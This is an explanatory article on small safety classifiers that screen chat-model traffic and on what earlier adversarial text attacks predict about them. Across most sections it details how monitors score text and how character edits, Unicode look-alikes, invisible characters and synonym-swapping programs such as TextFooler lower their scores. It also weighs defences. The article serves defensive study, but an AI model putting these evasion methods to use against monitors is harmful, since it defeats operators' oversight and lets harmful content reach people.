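# What Earlier Adversarial Text Attacks Predict About Small Safety Classifiers

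## Small safety classifiers and the research that came before them

A safety classifier is a model that labels a prompt or a reply as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer a chat model or an agent use one safety classifier to screen what the user sends, and the same one or another to screen the answer before the user gets it. The chat model or agent is the protected model. Some safety classifiers are themselves large language models and are expensive to run. A small monitor is a safety classifier cheap enough to run on every message. Its design is similar to that of the sentiment, news and toxicity classifiers that researchers learned to fool between about 2017 and 2022, and then tried to repair.

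*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared 33 systems from 17 developers on detection, false alarms, speed and cost. In content moderation, the best systems caught 93–96% of harmful texts, but nobody had tried to disguise those texts. The specialised classifiers ran about five times faster than general chat models doing the same job.

### One message through a small monitor

Suppose a user types "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?" A tokenizer first splits the sentence into subword tokens, pieces from a fixed list of tens of thousands. It keeps common words whole but splits rare or misspelt words into several tokens, which makes this step vulnerable to misspellings. The model then maps each token to a vector, a list of several hundred or more numbers learned in training.

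The vectors go through an encoder, a model such as BERT that turns a whole text into vectors for classification and does not generate text. In every layer each token's vector takes in something from the others, so that by the end the vector for "get" depends on "wine" and "carpet" too. The classifier condenses all of this into one vector *h* for the whole message, for example by averaging. A final layer multiplies *h* by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

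z = w·h + b, s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The number *s* is the harm score. If it exceeds a threshold, the monitor flags the message. The operator decides whether a flag leads to a refusal, a second check by a model that uses more compute, or only a log entry.

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documents two BERT-type classifiers that detect attempts to override a model's instructions. In its examples, "Hello, world!" scores 0.001 and a message telling the model to ignore its previous instructions scores 1.000. The classifiers take at most 512 tokens at a time, so Meta recommends splitting longer prompts into segments and scoring each one. This makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless segment has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless prompt of ten segments has a chance of nearly 10%.

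### Kinds of safety classifier

What differs from one kind to the next is mostly where *h* comes from, and how much of the machinery the developer trains.

To build a fine-tuned encoder, a developer takes a general-purpose encoder with tens to hundreds of millions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trains all of them further on labelled examples. Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, trained ModernBERT-large, a recent successor to BERT with 395 million parameters, on 127,465 labelled conversations. The resulting classifier, LeanGuard, has three final layers on the same *h*, so it can classify in a single pass whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is harmful, and whether the reply was a refusal. LeanGuard performed as well as a classifier three times its size that writes out its reasoning before each verdict, and used roughly a hundredth of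 the computation.

An embedding-based classifier uses a ready-made embedding model to turn each text into a vector, and the developer trains only a small network on top. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) uses 3,072-dimensional vectors from an OpenAI model. Its trained network has 0.85 million parameters, takes up 3.2 MB on disk and can be retrained in under two minutes when the policy changes. Singapore's government uses the classifier as a safety module for its own text services. The developer does not control the embedding model, however. If that model gives a harmful text and a harmless one nearly the same vector, no amount of training on top will separate them.

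The protected model can also supply the vector. As it processes a prompt, each of its layers produces intermediate vectors called activations, and a probe is a small classifier that takes these as input. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google has since deployed in Gemini. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is the formula above with activations in place of *h*. It scores each token, and a long prompt has thousands of them, so the designer must choose how to combine the scores. A linear probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks that the researchers had placed in very long prompts.

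Guard models are larger safety classifiers that developers make by fine-tuning a generative language model, usually one with one to nine billion parameters, although the guard models in *TRACE* (2026) range from 0.6 to 14 billion. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a current one with three billion. The operator writes the policy as a yes-or-no question and adds the text to judge. The model computes a raw value for "yes" and another for "no" as its next token, and a softmax turns the two into a score. With only two options, this is the same formula for *s* as before, where *z* is the "yes" value minus the "no" value. So a guard model's verdict also depends on whether a single score passes a threshold. But according to *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026), a verdict takes seconds on an ordinary processor, so in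 practice guard models need graphics processors.

### Where to put the threshold

A classifier's false negative rate is the share of harmful texts it passes as harmless, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless texts it flags as harmful. Moving the threshold lowers one rate and raises the other. The invented counts below are for a test set of 200 harmful and 10,000 harmless messages.

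| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, passed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 190 | 10 | 500 | 9,500 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 170 | 30 | 100 | 9,900 | 15% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 120 | 80 | 10 | 9,990 | 40% | 0.1% |

The error rates in the middle row would produce mostly false alarms in real traffic, where harmful messages are much rarer than in a test set. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, then out of a million messages the monitor would catch 85 of the 100 harmful ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Operators therefore tend to choose a false positive rate first and accept whatever false negative rate follows. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) set thresholds so that a classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of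 real chats. The final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 exchanges in a million.

Kramár and colleagues balanced false positives against missed attacks by choosing the threshold with the lowest weighted average of error rates over several validation sets. The weights were 50 for false positives in ordinary traffic, 5 for false negatives, and 2 for false positives among harmless security questions that look like attacks. On new data, the probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and missed 8.6% of short, undisguised attacks.

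Some classifiers have no adjustable threshold. If an operator asks a chat model only for a verdict, each wording of the question gives one fixed pair of error rates. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested four wordings on harmless prompts and on prompts containing hidden instructions. Detection ranged from 11%, with 1.4% false positives, to 93%, with 18.9% false positives.

Summary figures can hide how much a classifier misses at a low false positive rate. One such figure is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M* reports nearly the same AUC for the old and new versions of the larger classifier, 0.987 and 0.998. But at a 1% false positive rate, the old version catches 21.2% of attacks and the new one 97.5%. LeanGuard has a respectable average F1, which combines the share of harmful texts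 caught with the share of flags that are correct, of 82.9 out of 100. Yet Na reports that at a 1% false positive rate it catches only 44.8% of harmful texts, even when no one has altered them to evade detection.

The threshold also determines how hard an attacker has to work. A harmful message with a score of 0.93 has *z* = 2.59. To get it past the monitor, the attacker has to lower *z* by 2.59 if the threshold is 0.5 (*z* = 0), but by only 0.39 if the threshold is 0.9 (*z* = 2.20). A robustness figure is therefore hard to use if the threshold isn't reported with it.

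### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial example is a text that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although its correct label has not changed. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes this as evasion, in which the attacker changes only the input and leaves the trained model as it is. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition. A classifier *f* gives a text *x* its correct label, *f(x) = y*. The attacker adds a small perturbation *η* to get *x′ = x + η*, but *f(x′) ≠ y*.

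The plus sign comes from work on images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to notice. Words can't be changed by such tiny amounts, so for text it is more natural to define a perturbation set, which contains all the altered versions of a text that an attacker is assumed to be able to use. One such set might contain every version with at most two changed letters. Another might allow each word to be replaced by any of five synonyms. These sets grow quickly. For a 20-word sentence, the second has 6^20 members, about 3.7 quadrillion, so attacks don't try them all. An attack is a method for searching the set, and if it finds nothing, the set may still contain a harmful text that gets past the classifier.

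The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of texts classified correctly before an attack that are classified wrongly after it. In the table above, at a threshold of 0.5, the monitor catches 170 of 200 harmful messages. If an attack gets 51 of those 170 through, its success rate is 30%. The false negative rate rises from 15% to 40.5%, because it also counts the 30 messages that the monitor missed before the attack. *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (Bassani and Sanchez, 2025) treats the false negative rate on attacked prompts as the attack success rate, so comparing its numbers with older ones requires knowing how many prompts each classifier missed before the attack.

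Attacks also differ in what the attacker can access. A white-box attack uses the classifier's weights, while a black-box attack uses only its outputs, which may be scores or bare labels. An attacker without the weights can also build a substitute classifier, craft examples against it, and try them on the real target. This works when the examples transfer, meaning that examples made against one classifier also succeed against another. White-box attacks are often possible because many safety classifiers are free to download. Bassani and Sanchez counted more than 1.2 million downloads of one guard model, Llama Guard 3 8B, by February 2025. LionGuard 2 falls in between because its small trained network is public but the embedding model underneath is not.

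### From spam filters to guard models

The earliest of this research was on spam. By the mid-2000s researchers were studying how senders evaded statistical spam filters, for instance by padding a message with words typical of honest mail. In 2017 researchers turned to Perspective, Google's service for scoring the toxicity of online comments. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) describes how extra full stops and spaces were enough to lower Perspective's scores. In the same year Robin Jia and Percy Liang published what Zhang and colleagues regard as the first attack on neural networks for text, which targeted networks that answer questions about a passage. From 2019 researchers attacked BERT and related models with methods such as TextFooler, which replaces the most influential words with synonyms until the label changes. Guard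 models arrived in 2023 with Meta's Llama Guard, a seven-billion-parameter model that takes a list of harm categories along with the text and labels the text safe or unsafe. Most guard models since have followed that pattern.

Earlier research on adversarial text attacks can help predict whether a small monitor will withstand attacks. The classifiers in that research had the same components, and the results show how they failed and which defenses kept working. Some of these results may not carry over, though. An attack on a film-review classifier succeeded if it changed the label from positive to negative, but a harmful request that gets past a monitor helps the attacker only if the protected model still gives a harmful answer.

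The protected model is also often far more capable than the classifier in front of it. A sentiment classifier had no such model behind it, so altered text was useless as an attack unless people could read it. Bassani and Sanchez note that most large language models can follow a prompt full of typos or camouflaged keywords, and that general-purpose models can even decode ciphers that defeated every guard model they tested. Attackers can therefore use alterations that the older studies had little reason to consider.

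Training data has also changed, probably to the defender's advantage, though it is hard to say by how much. The older classifiers were mostly trained on ordinary reviews, news stories and comments, while Meta trained Prompt Guard 2 on a large corpus of known attacks. Training sets have also grown. *TRACE* lists 13,997 training samples for the first Llama Guard and 2.8 million for YuFeng-XGuard, a guard model from 2026. Bassani and Sanchez suspect that ciphers worked so well partly because most guard models had not been trained on any. Even so, Mistral still warns in the model card for *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, released in August 2026, that encoded or transliterated text can make the classifier less reliable.

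## Changing characters: misspellings, spacing and look-alike letters

For an encoder, a single changed letter can turn one familiar token into several rare ones. In the film review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness", BERT reads "beautiful" as one token because the whole word is on its token list. The misspelling "beuatiful" is not on the list, so the tokenizer works through it from the left, taking the longest piece it can find each time, and ends up with something like "be", "ua", "ti" and "ful".

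In training, the vector for "beautiful" came to reflect the praise that usually surrounds the word. The fragments of a misspelled "beautiful" appear in many unrelated words, so their vectors carry little of that meaning. Later layers can sometimes rebuild the original word from the fragments and the rest of the sentence, but only if the training text contained enough similar misspellings.

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, used this review as an example and measured how often such edits succeed. They allowed an attacker to swap two neighbouring letters, drop a letter, add one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. The attacker could not change the first or last letter of a word, because people can read a word with jumbled inner letters. For each review they tried every allowed edit until the label changed.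 One edit per review cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, slightly worse than guessing, which is an attack success rate of 49%. Two edits cut accuracy to 24.6%. Human readers found the original sentiment intact in 48 of 50 reviews that had fooled the classifier, and in 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

BERT was more fragile than an older word-level network that was less accurate on clean text. The word-level network's accuracy in this study fell from 79.2% to 58.6%. Word-level classifiers have a fixed dictionary and give every word outside it the same "unknown" vector, so a misspelling usually just removes the word. BERT uses subword tokens, so almost every misspelling produces a different input. There are about 200 ways to add one letter inside "beautiful", and the attacker needs only one that works. That probably explains why added letters hurt BERT the most (46.2% accuracy) and swapped letters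 the least (64.1%).

### From hand-made typos to ranked words

Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues ran the first tests on a deployed classifier by hand. In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments* (February 2017), they took nine phrases from Perspective's demonstration website and altered the insulting words. Doubling one letter in "idiot" lowered one phrase's toxicity score from 84% to 20%, and adding a full stop inside "stupid" lowered another's from 86% to 2%. All nine phrases scored between 79% and 91% before the edits and 20% or below afterwards. An edit that worked in one phrase tended to work in others, so an attacker could build a reusable list of edits.

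Nine phrases is a small sample, but the researchers did not search for the most effective edits, so better ones may exist. Perspective's score seemed to depend heavily on single words, since "It's stupid and wrong" scored 89% and "It's not stupid and wrong" still scored 83%. A classifier like that is easy to fool by making those words unrecognisable.

DeepWordBug, which Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, automated the search for those words. It needs only the classifier's scores. One version replaces each word *xᵢ* in turn with the "unknown" token and measures the change in the score *F* for the current label:

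importance(xᵢ) = F(x) − F(x with xᵢ unknown)

If a review scores 0.95 for "positive", and 0.60 when "beautiful" is replaced with an unknown token, the importance of "beautiful" is 0.35. The program then misspells the highest-ranked words until it reaches its edit limit.

Gao and colleagues tested their program, DeepWordBug, on eight datasets with a limit of 30 character edits per text. With the ranking method that worked best against each, a word-level network lost 68% of its accuracy on average and a character-level network lost 48%. On the Enron collection of spam and ordinary email, the word-level network's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 25.8% after the program misspelt 30 of about 190 words. Misspelling randomly chosen words left it at 67.8%, and across all eight datasets this network lost only 7% of its accuracy to random misspellings. The limit was generous for short texts, though. News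 items in one dataset averaged 41 words, so 30 edits could reach most of the words in an item.

*TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) needed far fewer edits. It ranks the sentences by importance, then the words inside them. For each important word it tries five changes: a space inside the word, a deleted letter, two swapped letters, a look-alike or neighbouring character, and a word of similar meaning. It keeps the change that lowers the score most, and abandons the attempt if the text's similarity to the original, measured automatically, falls too low.

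Perspective classified 98.7% of the test comments correctly before the attack. TextBugger succeeded on 60.1% of them by changing 5.6% of the words, or about three in a comment of average length. DeepWordBug succeeded on 33.5% by changing 10% of the words. TextBugger's success rate against four other toxicity classifiers ranged from 58% to 82%. People gave the original label to 94.9% of a sample of altered texts, compared with 95.5% of unaltered texts.

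Li and colleagues also tried randomly changing 10% of the words in messages to toxicity classifiers they had trained themselves, and succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. TextBugger, with access to the weights, succeeded at least 82% of the time on the same classifiers. Anyone who tests a monitor by adding random typos to harmful messages will therefore greatly overestimate its robustness.

### Look-alike and invisible characters

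An attacker can misspell only so many letters before a word becomes unreadable, but can change more of them by using characters that look similar. In *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019) randomly replaced characters in a text with look-alikes, such as "ĉ" for "c", and asked six people to restore the originals. Even with 80% of the characters replaced, the participants recovered at least 93% of them.

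Software that labels parts of speech fell below 60% of its normal accuracy when the program replaced 40% of the characters. Toxicity classification declined less, with AUC falling by 30% when the program replaced 90% of the characters. But random scores give an AUC of 0.5, so a classifier that starts near 1 would have lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. When the program replaced only 10% of the characters, 24.1% of toxic comments received a lower toxicity score, while only 3.2% of harmless comments received a higher one.

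This program changed characters without targeting particular words. In 55% of the cases where it lowered a toxic comment's score, it had by chance changed one of 20 offensive words that the researchers had listed. An attacker who targeted those words first would presumably need far fewer changes.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, removed the visible traces altogether. They used features of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number:

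- Invisible characters, such as a space of zero width, take up no room on the screen.
- Look-alikes from other alphabets, such as the Cyrillic "а", have a different number from the Latin letter.
- Direction controls make the screen show characters in a different order from the stored one.
- Deletion characters make the screen hide a letter that is still in the stored text.

A search program placed up to five of these changes in each text, guided by the classifier's output. On 250 toxic sentences, look-alikes, reorderings and deletions reduced the performance of IBM's open-source toxicity classifier by up to 75%. On an emotion classifier built on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, up to 79.2% of attacks produced the label the attacker wanted. Invisible characters had no effect on either classifier. Boucher and colleagues think the tokenizers probably discarded them, which is plausible,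 since BERT's standard tokenizer removes control characters first.

All of these tricks rely on a difference between the stored text and what a person sees on a screen. A small monitor may be checking text that no person will see, and the protected model receives the same stored characters as the monitor. The alteration therefore helps an attacker only if the protected model handles the odd characters better than the monitor does, as it often will.

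### Cleaning the text before classification

An operator can try to undo such changes before the text reaches the classifier. Each step has drawbacks that depend on who uses the service.

**Removing invisible and control characters.** This step has the fewest drawbacks. The software deletes zero-width characters, applies deletion characters, and puts reordered text into the order a screen would show. English text loses almost nothing, but Persian uses a zero-width character inside many words, and some emoji are several symbols joined by a different one. Boucher and colleagues suggest that applications that need these characters add them to the tokenizer's vocabulary.

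**Unicode normalization.** The standard NFKC procedure replaces variant forms of a character with the plain one, such as full-width letters with ordinary letters. It also turns "x²" into "x2", which loses the exponent in mathematical text. NFKC keeps accents, so an operator who wants "ĉ" to become "c" has to strip them separately. Stripping accents can change a word's meaning in other languages. For example, the Spanish *año* (year) becomes *ano* (anus), which a classifier for offensive text could wrongly flag.

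NFKC also leaves the Cyrillic "а" unchanged, because it is a different letter from the Latin "a". Replacing look-alikes from other alphabets requires a table of equivalents. The Unicode Consortium publishes one, but applying it everywhere would mangle Russian and Greek text. Eger and colleagues tried a simple version that replaced every non-standard character with the most similar standard one. Against accented letters, it restored performance almost to the level on clean text. It slightly lowered performance on unaltered English, which contains some foreign names and words.

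Boucher and colleagues tested a more drastic defense on a translation model. They rendered the text as an image and ran character recognition on it, so that the model received only what a person would see. This stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most attacks that used look-alikes. But recognition errors lowered the translation score on clean text by 6.2%, and processing every message this way adds a lot of computation to a monitor whose main advantage is that it needs little.

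**Spelling correction.** Normalization leaves "beuatiful" unchanged because all its letters are ordinary. Li and colleagues ran a commercial Microsoft spelling checker over their finished adversarial texts. TextBugger's success rate fell from 60.1% to 35.6% against Perspective, and from 61.8% to 14.8% against IBM's classifier. Where the attack had swapped one word for another, the checker corrected fewer than 10% of the substitutes, since they were properly spelt. These results somewhat overstate the checker's effectiveness, because the attack had not been designed to evade it.

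Pruthi and colleagues trained a small network for the job. It represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, and predicts the intended word from that and the rest of the sentence. Swapping inner letters leaves this representation unchanged, so the network predicts the same word as it would without the swap. Other edits can change the representation, so the network may predict a different word. When it doesn't recognise a word, it can pass the word on unchanged, use a second network with a larger vocabulary, or substitute a neutral word such as "a". If it passes unknown words on, any misspelling in them reaches BERT, and a single swap still lowers accuracy from 89.8% to 85.5%. The table gives BERT's accuracy on film reviews, in per cent, when the attacker could choose among all four kinds of edit.

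| Defence | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Further training on attacked reviews | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Off-the-shelf spelling corrector | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Word recognition, unknown words unchanged | 89.8 | 68.0 | 58.5 |
| Word recognition, second network | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Word recognition, neutral word | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The version with the second network made the fewest mistakes in recognising words (6.9%, against 10.6% for the neutral word), but the neutral word gave better protection. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, which is the number of different inputs an attacker can still produce after correction, divided by the number of edits tried. Sensitivity was about 11% with the neutral word and 30% when unknown words passed through unchanged. A corrector that often guesses wrong can still protect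 well if it always makes the same guess, because the attacker can then produce few different inputs.

This finding is a problem for safety classifiers because replacing an unknown word in a harmful request with "a" may remove the only word that made the request harmful. In a film review, "a" favours neither label. The harmful word may well be rare, such as the name of a chemical, a drug or a piece of malware. Even in the original experiments, using the neutral word lowered accuracy on clean text from 89% to 84% when the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same, because it replaced correctly spelt names. Slang, program code and foreign words are likely to be replaced in the same way. Hosseini and colleagues warned in 2017 that spelling correction might also cause more false alarms. This would happen whenever a corrector changed a harmless unfamiliar word into an offensive one.

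*Robust Encodings* (Jones, Jia and colleagues, 2020) assigns the same code to words that are easy to confuse and trains the classifier on the codes, instead of trying to guess the intended word. For example, the typo "aut" could come from "at" or "aunt". If both words have the same code, it doesn't matter which one the writer meant.

The difficulty is deciding how many words should share a code. If every word had the same one, no typo could change the classifier's answer, but the answer would be useless. If every word had its own, typos would do as much damage as before. Jones and colleagues call these two aims stability and fidelity. They measure stability as

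Stab = −Σ ρ(w) · |B(w)|

where *ρ(w)* is how common the word *w* is, and *|B(w)|* is the number of different codes that its typos can lead to. The best value is −1, when all the typos of every word lead to a single code. To reach it, any two words that share a typo must also share a code, and this can chain together words that are not alike. "At" and "about" have no typo in common, but both share one with "abet", so all three would get the same code. A second version of the method weighs stability against fidelity and gives "at" and "about" separate codes. Only the rare word "abet" then has typos that lead to more than one code.

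Each sentence has only a few possible encodings, so a computer can check all of them and establish whether any allowed typo changes the answer. This is a form of certificate, a proof that covers every text in a stated perturbation set. Jones and colleagues allowed one typo in every word. Averaged over six language tasks, BERT with robust encodings was correct on 71.3% of texts no matter which allowed typos were made. With the word recognition of Pruthi and colleagues instead, BERT was correct on 35.3% against a simple search for damaging typos. The earlier figure of 75% came from a much weaker attacker, who could make one edit in a whole review.

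The guarantee does not cover two typos in the same word, or a word broken up by spaces. Any string that is neither in the vocabulary nor one typo away from a word in it gets the same "unknown" code, so most foreign-language text and much program code would reach the classifier as a row of identical symbols. This discards too much information for the method to work as a general defence for a monitor that serves many languages, but it might be worth trying for a service with a narrow English vocabulary.

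**Hardened tokenization.** Spaces inside words need separate treatment because a spelling corrector normally works on one word at a time. Meta says it refined the tokenization of Prompt Guard 2 to resist manipulated spacing and fragmented tokens. It also used larger training sets and a new training objective, so the big improvement over the first version can't be attributed to tokenization alone.

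One way to harden a tokenizer is to delete the spaces and match the longest known pieces again, which turns "b e a u t i f u l" back into one token. But this also turns "now here" into "nowhere" and removes the indentation that Python programs depend on. Deleting full stops inside words would similarly undo the dots used in the 2017 attack but break web addresses and file names. An operator who picks the larger Prompt Guard 2 model for its languages should also be careful not to put an English-only cleaning step in front of it. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, that model was trained on attacks in English and other languages, while the smaller one suits developers who need only English.

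Some filters detect altered text without trying to repair it. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes measuring the average number of characters per token. "Beautiful" has nine characters in one token, while "beuatiful" split into four tokens averages 2.25. Heavy obfuscation lowers the average for the whole message, but one misspelt word barely changes it. In a message of 400 characters and 100 tokens, three extra tokens lower the average only from 4.0 to 3.9. Code and less common languages also split into short tokens, so a strict limit would flag many honest users.

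### The prediction for safety classifiers

If small monitors behave like these older classifiers, a few well-chosen character edits should sharply raise the false negative rate of a fine-tuned encoder, even one that does very well on clean text. Random typos should do much less damage. Basic cleaning should remove invisible characters and most accents with little harm to English text, but misspellings and broken-up words should still cause errors. Guard models also use subword tokens, so they should show the same weakness, though perhaps a milder one because they have trained on more misspelt text.

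The size of the effect is harder to predict. The classification of a short review can depend on one adjective, whereas a harmful request often contains several words that give it away, so one edit should achieve less. But the attacker can make many more edits, since only the protected model has to understand the text, and a high threshold for flagging text makes the attack easier. The older results would be a poor guide if chosen edits barely reduced monitors' accuracy, or if random edits reduced it just as much.

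## Replacing words, and whether the replacements keep the meaning

Spelling correction does little against an attacker who replaces whole words, for example by writing "engineered" instead of "contrived" in a film review. But unlike a misspelling, a replacement word may change the meaning of the text. If it turns a bad review into a good one, the classifier is right to change its answer, and the attack has failed. Researchers have disagreed since 2020 about how often this happens.

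### How TextFooler works

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, the best-known program of this kind. It uses the classifier's scores but not its weights. One text it attacked was a negative film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The program attacks a text in five steps.

1. It ranks the words by their influence on the score, as DeepWordBug does, but deletes each word in turn instead of replacing it with the "unknown" token. When a deletion flips the label, the program also adds the rise in the other label's score, which moves such words up the ranking. It skips common function words such as "the", because replacing them would ruin the grammar.
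2. For the most influential word, it lists up to 50 near-synonyms. It finds them in a table of word vectors and measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. A candidate needs a similarity above 0.7. In ordinary word vectors "good" and "bad" lie close together, since they occur in similar sentences. TextFooler therefore uses vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart.
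3. It drops every candidate that is a different part of speech from the original word.
4. It puts each remaining candidate into the review and compares the text before and after with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a whole sentence into one vector. Candidates that change this vector too much drop out.
5. If any of the remaining candidates flips the label, the program picks the one with the highest sentence similarity and stops. Otherwise it keeps the one that lowers the score most and goes on to the next word.

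In this review, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances", and "totally" became "fully". The complaint is the same, but the classifier changed its answer from negative to positive.

Jin and colleagues attacked BERT with 1,000 texts from each of five datasets. The table gives its accuracy before and after.

| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed |
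|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% |
| News topics (AG News) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% |
| Real or fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% |

These falls correspond to attack success rates between 80% and 93%. The program changed about three words in a one-sentence review, nine in a news item and thirteen in a full film review.

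BERT still did better than the two older word-level networks in the same study, whose accuracy fell below 4% on everything except fake news. BERT had been more fragile than the older networks against misspellings. This is likely because its general training covered most real words in many contexts, so it can still interpret a synonym, while a misspelling leaves it only fragments of a word.

Even so, the replacements tend to be words that are rare in the classifier's training data. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) counted how often the words TextFooler removed and their replacements appeared in the AG News training data. The median removed word appeared 736 times, and the median replacement 18 times. Of the removed words, 67% were relatively most common in news on the correct topic, compared with 25% of the replacements, which is what chance would give with four topics.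 So a typical swap replaces a word that indicated the correct topic with one that doesn't indicate any particular topic.

### Attacks in one direction

On the fake-news task, overall accuracy doesn't show how differently the attack affected the two classes. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make the classifier label a real article as fake, and much harder to do the reverse. Suppose that half of the test articles were fake and that the attack flipped every real one. An overall accuracy of 19.3% would then mean that the classifier still caught 39% of the fake articles, which is the only figure that matters to someone spreading fake news.

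Attacks on safety classifiers are one-sided in the same way, since an attacker rarely gains anything when a monitor blocks a harmless request. Averaging results over harmful and harmless texts can therefore understate or overstate a classifier's robustness, depending on which class is easier to disguise.

It may well be easier to get harmful text past a classifier than to get harmless text flagged. In *TaeBench*, Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2024) ran 25 attacks on toxicity classifiers, including TextFooler and several that misspell words. They collected 936,742 toxic texts that a classifier had passed as harmless. Using the same attacks to get harmless texts flagged as toxic, they collected only 102,667, and they noted that this search seemed harder. The totals depend on how many texts of each kind the search began with, so the ratio of about nine to one is only a rough guide to the difference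 in difficulty.

The label probably depends on different things in fake-news detection and toxicity detection. An awkward word swap can make a real article look fake, but it is unlikely to make a fake one look professional. A comment may be labeled toxic because of two or three insulting words, and replacing them leaves little for the classifier to detect. Harmful requests seem closer to toxic comments in this respect.

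### Other ways to find replacement words

Other word-replacement programs differ mainly in where they get their candidate words and how strictly they check them. Alzantot and colleagues published a genetic search in 2018, the year before TextFooler. The search makes many altered copies of a text, keeps those that come closest to getting the wrong label, combines them, adds random swaps, and repeats.

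Jin and colleagues reported that TextFooler beat the genetic search on full film reviews, succeeding 99.7% of the time against 97.0% and changing about a third as many words. But TextFooler's apparent lead came from looser limits on what counted as a synonym. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give its minimum word similarity as 0.5, not the 0.7 in its paper, while the genetic search required 0.75. When they gave both programs TextFooler's limits, the genetic search did better on one-sentence film reviews (95.0% against 91.1%), though it needed over 40 times as many queries.

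PWWS, another program from 2019, takes its candidates from WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense, and applies no further check. BERT-Attack and BAE (both 2020) use the language model BERT to propose words. BERT was trained to fill gaps in sentences, so it can list words that fit a given place. But a word that fits may not keep the meaning, since "good" and "bad" fit equally well in "the film was ___".

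BERT-Attack uses 48 candidate replacements per word, can change up to 40% of the text, and requires a sentence similarity of only 0.2. BAE uses 50 candidates but requires a similarity of 0.936. When Hauser and colleagues ran both attacks on AG News, BERT-Attack succeeded on 79.4% of texts and BAE on 14.3%.

### What people made of the altered texts

Jin and colleagues had two native speakers label a mixture of original and altered texts. Their labels for 100 altered one-sentence film reviews matched those for the originals 92% of the time. These reviews came from an attack on one of the older networks, not on BERT. The labels matched 85% of the time for 100 items from SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Small changes in wording can more easily change the correct label in SNLI. For example, "a kid with red hat is running" implies that a kid is running,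 but not that a girl is.

The same judges also rated whether each altered text was similar to the original, and the altered reviews averaged 0.91 out of 1. Morris and colleagues thought this question was too easy, because two long sentences that differ in a few words look similar whatever those words are. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic search 2.70. In one review, TextFooler changed a "riveting" film to a "baffling" one and a "romantic ride" to a "sappy motorbike". BERT then changed its answer from positive to negative, and many readers might have done the same.

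Morris and colleagues next raised TextFooler's minimum similarity scores until people agreed, on average, that the replacements kept the meaning. This required minimums of 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences. They also added a grammar checker. With these changes, TextFooler's success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on one-sentence film reviews, and it was below 15% on all five datasets they tried. The word minimum caused most of the drop. Without it, the success rate rose to between 53% and 87%.

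Hauser and colleagues reached the harshest verdict. They showed crowdworkers 100 swaps from each of four attacks, each in a short stretch of its original text with the changed word highlighted, and asked whether the change preserved the meaning. For TextFooler, the average answer was "somewhat agree" or better for only 24% of swaps. They then estimated how many whole texts would pass if every swap in them had to pass:

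P(valid) ≈ Σ p(i) · qⁱ

Here *p(i)* is the share of successful attacks that changed *i* words, and *q* is the share of acceptable swaps. With *q* = 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of passing, a text with two has a 6% chance, and a text with three has little more than a 1% chance. The totals were about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, so the paper concludes that 96% to 99% of the attacks do not preserve meaning.

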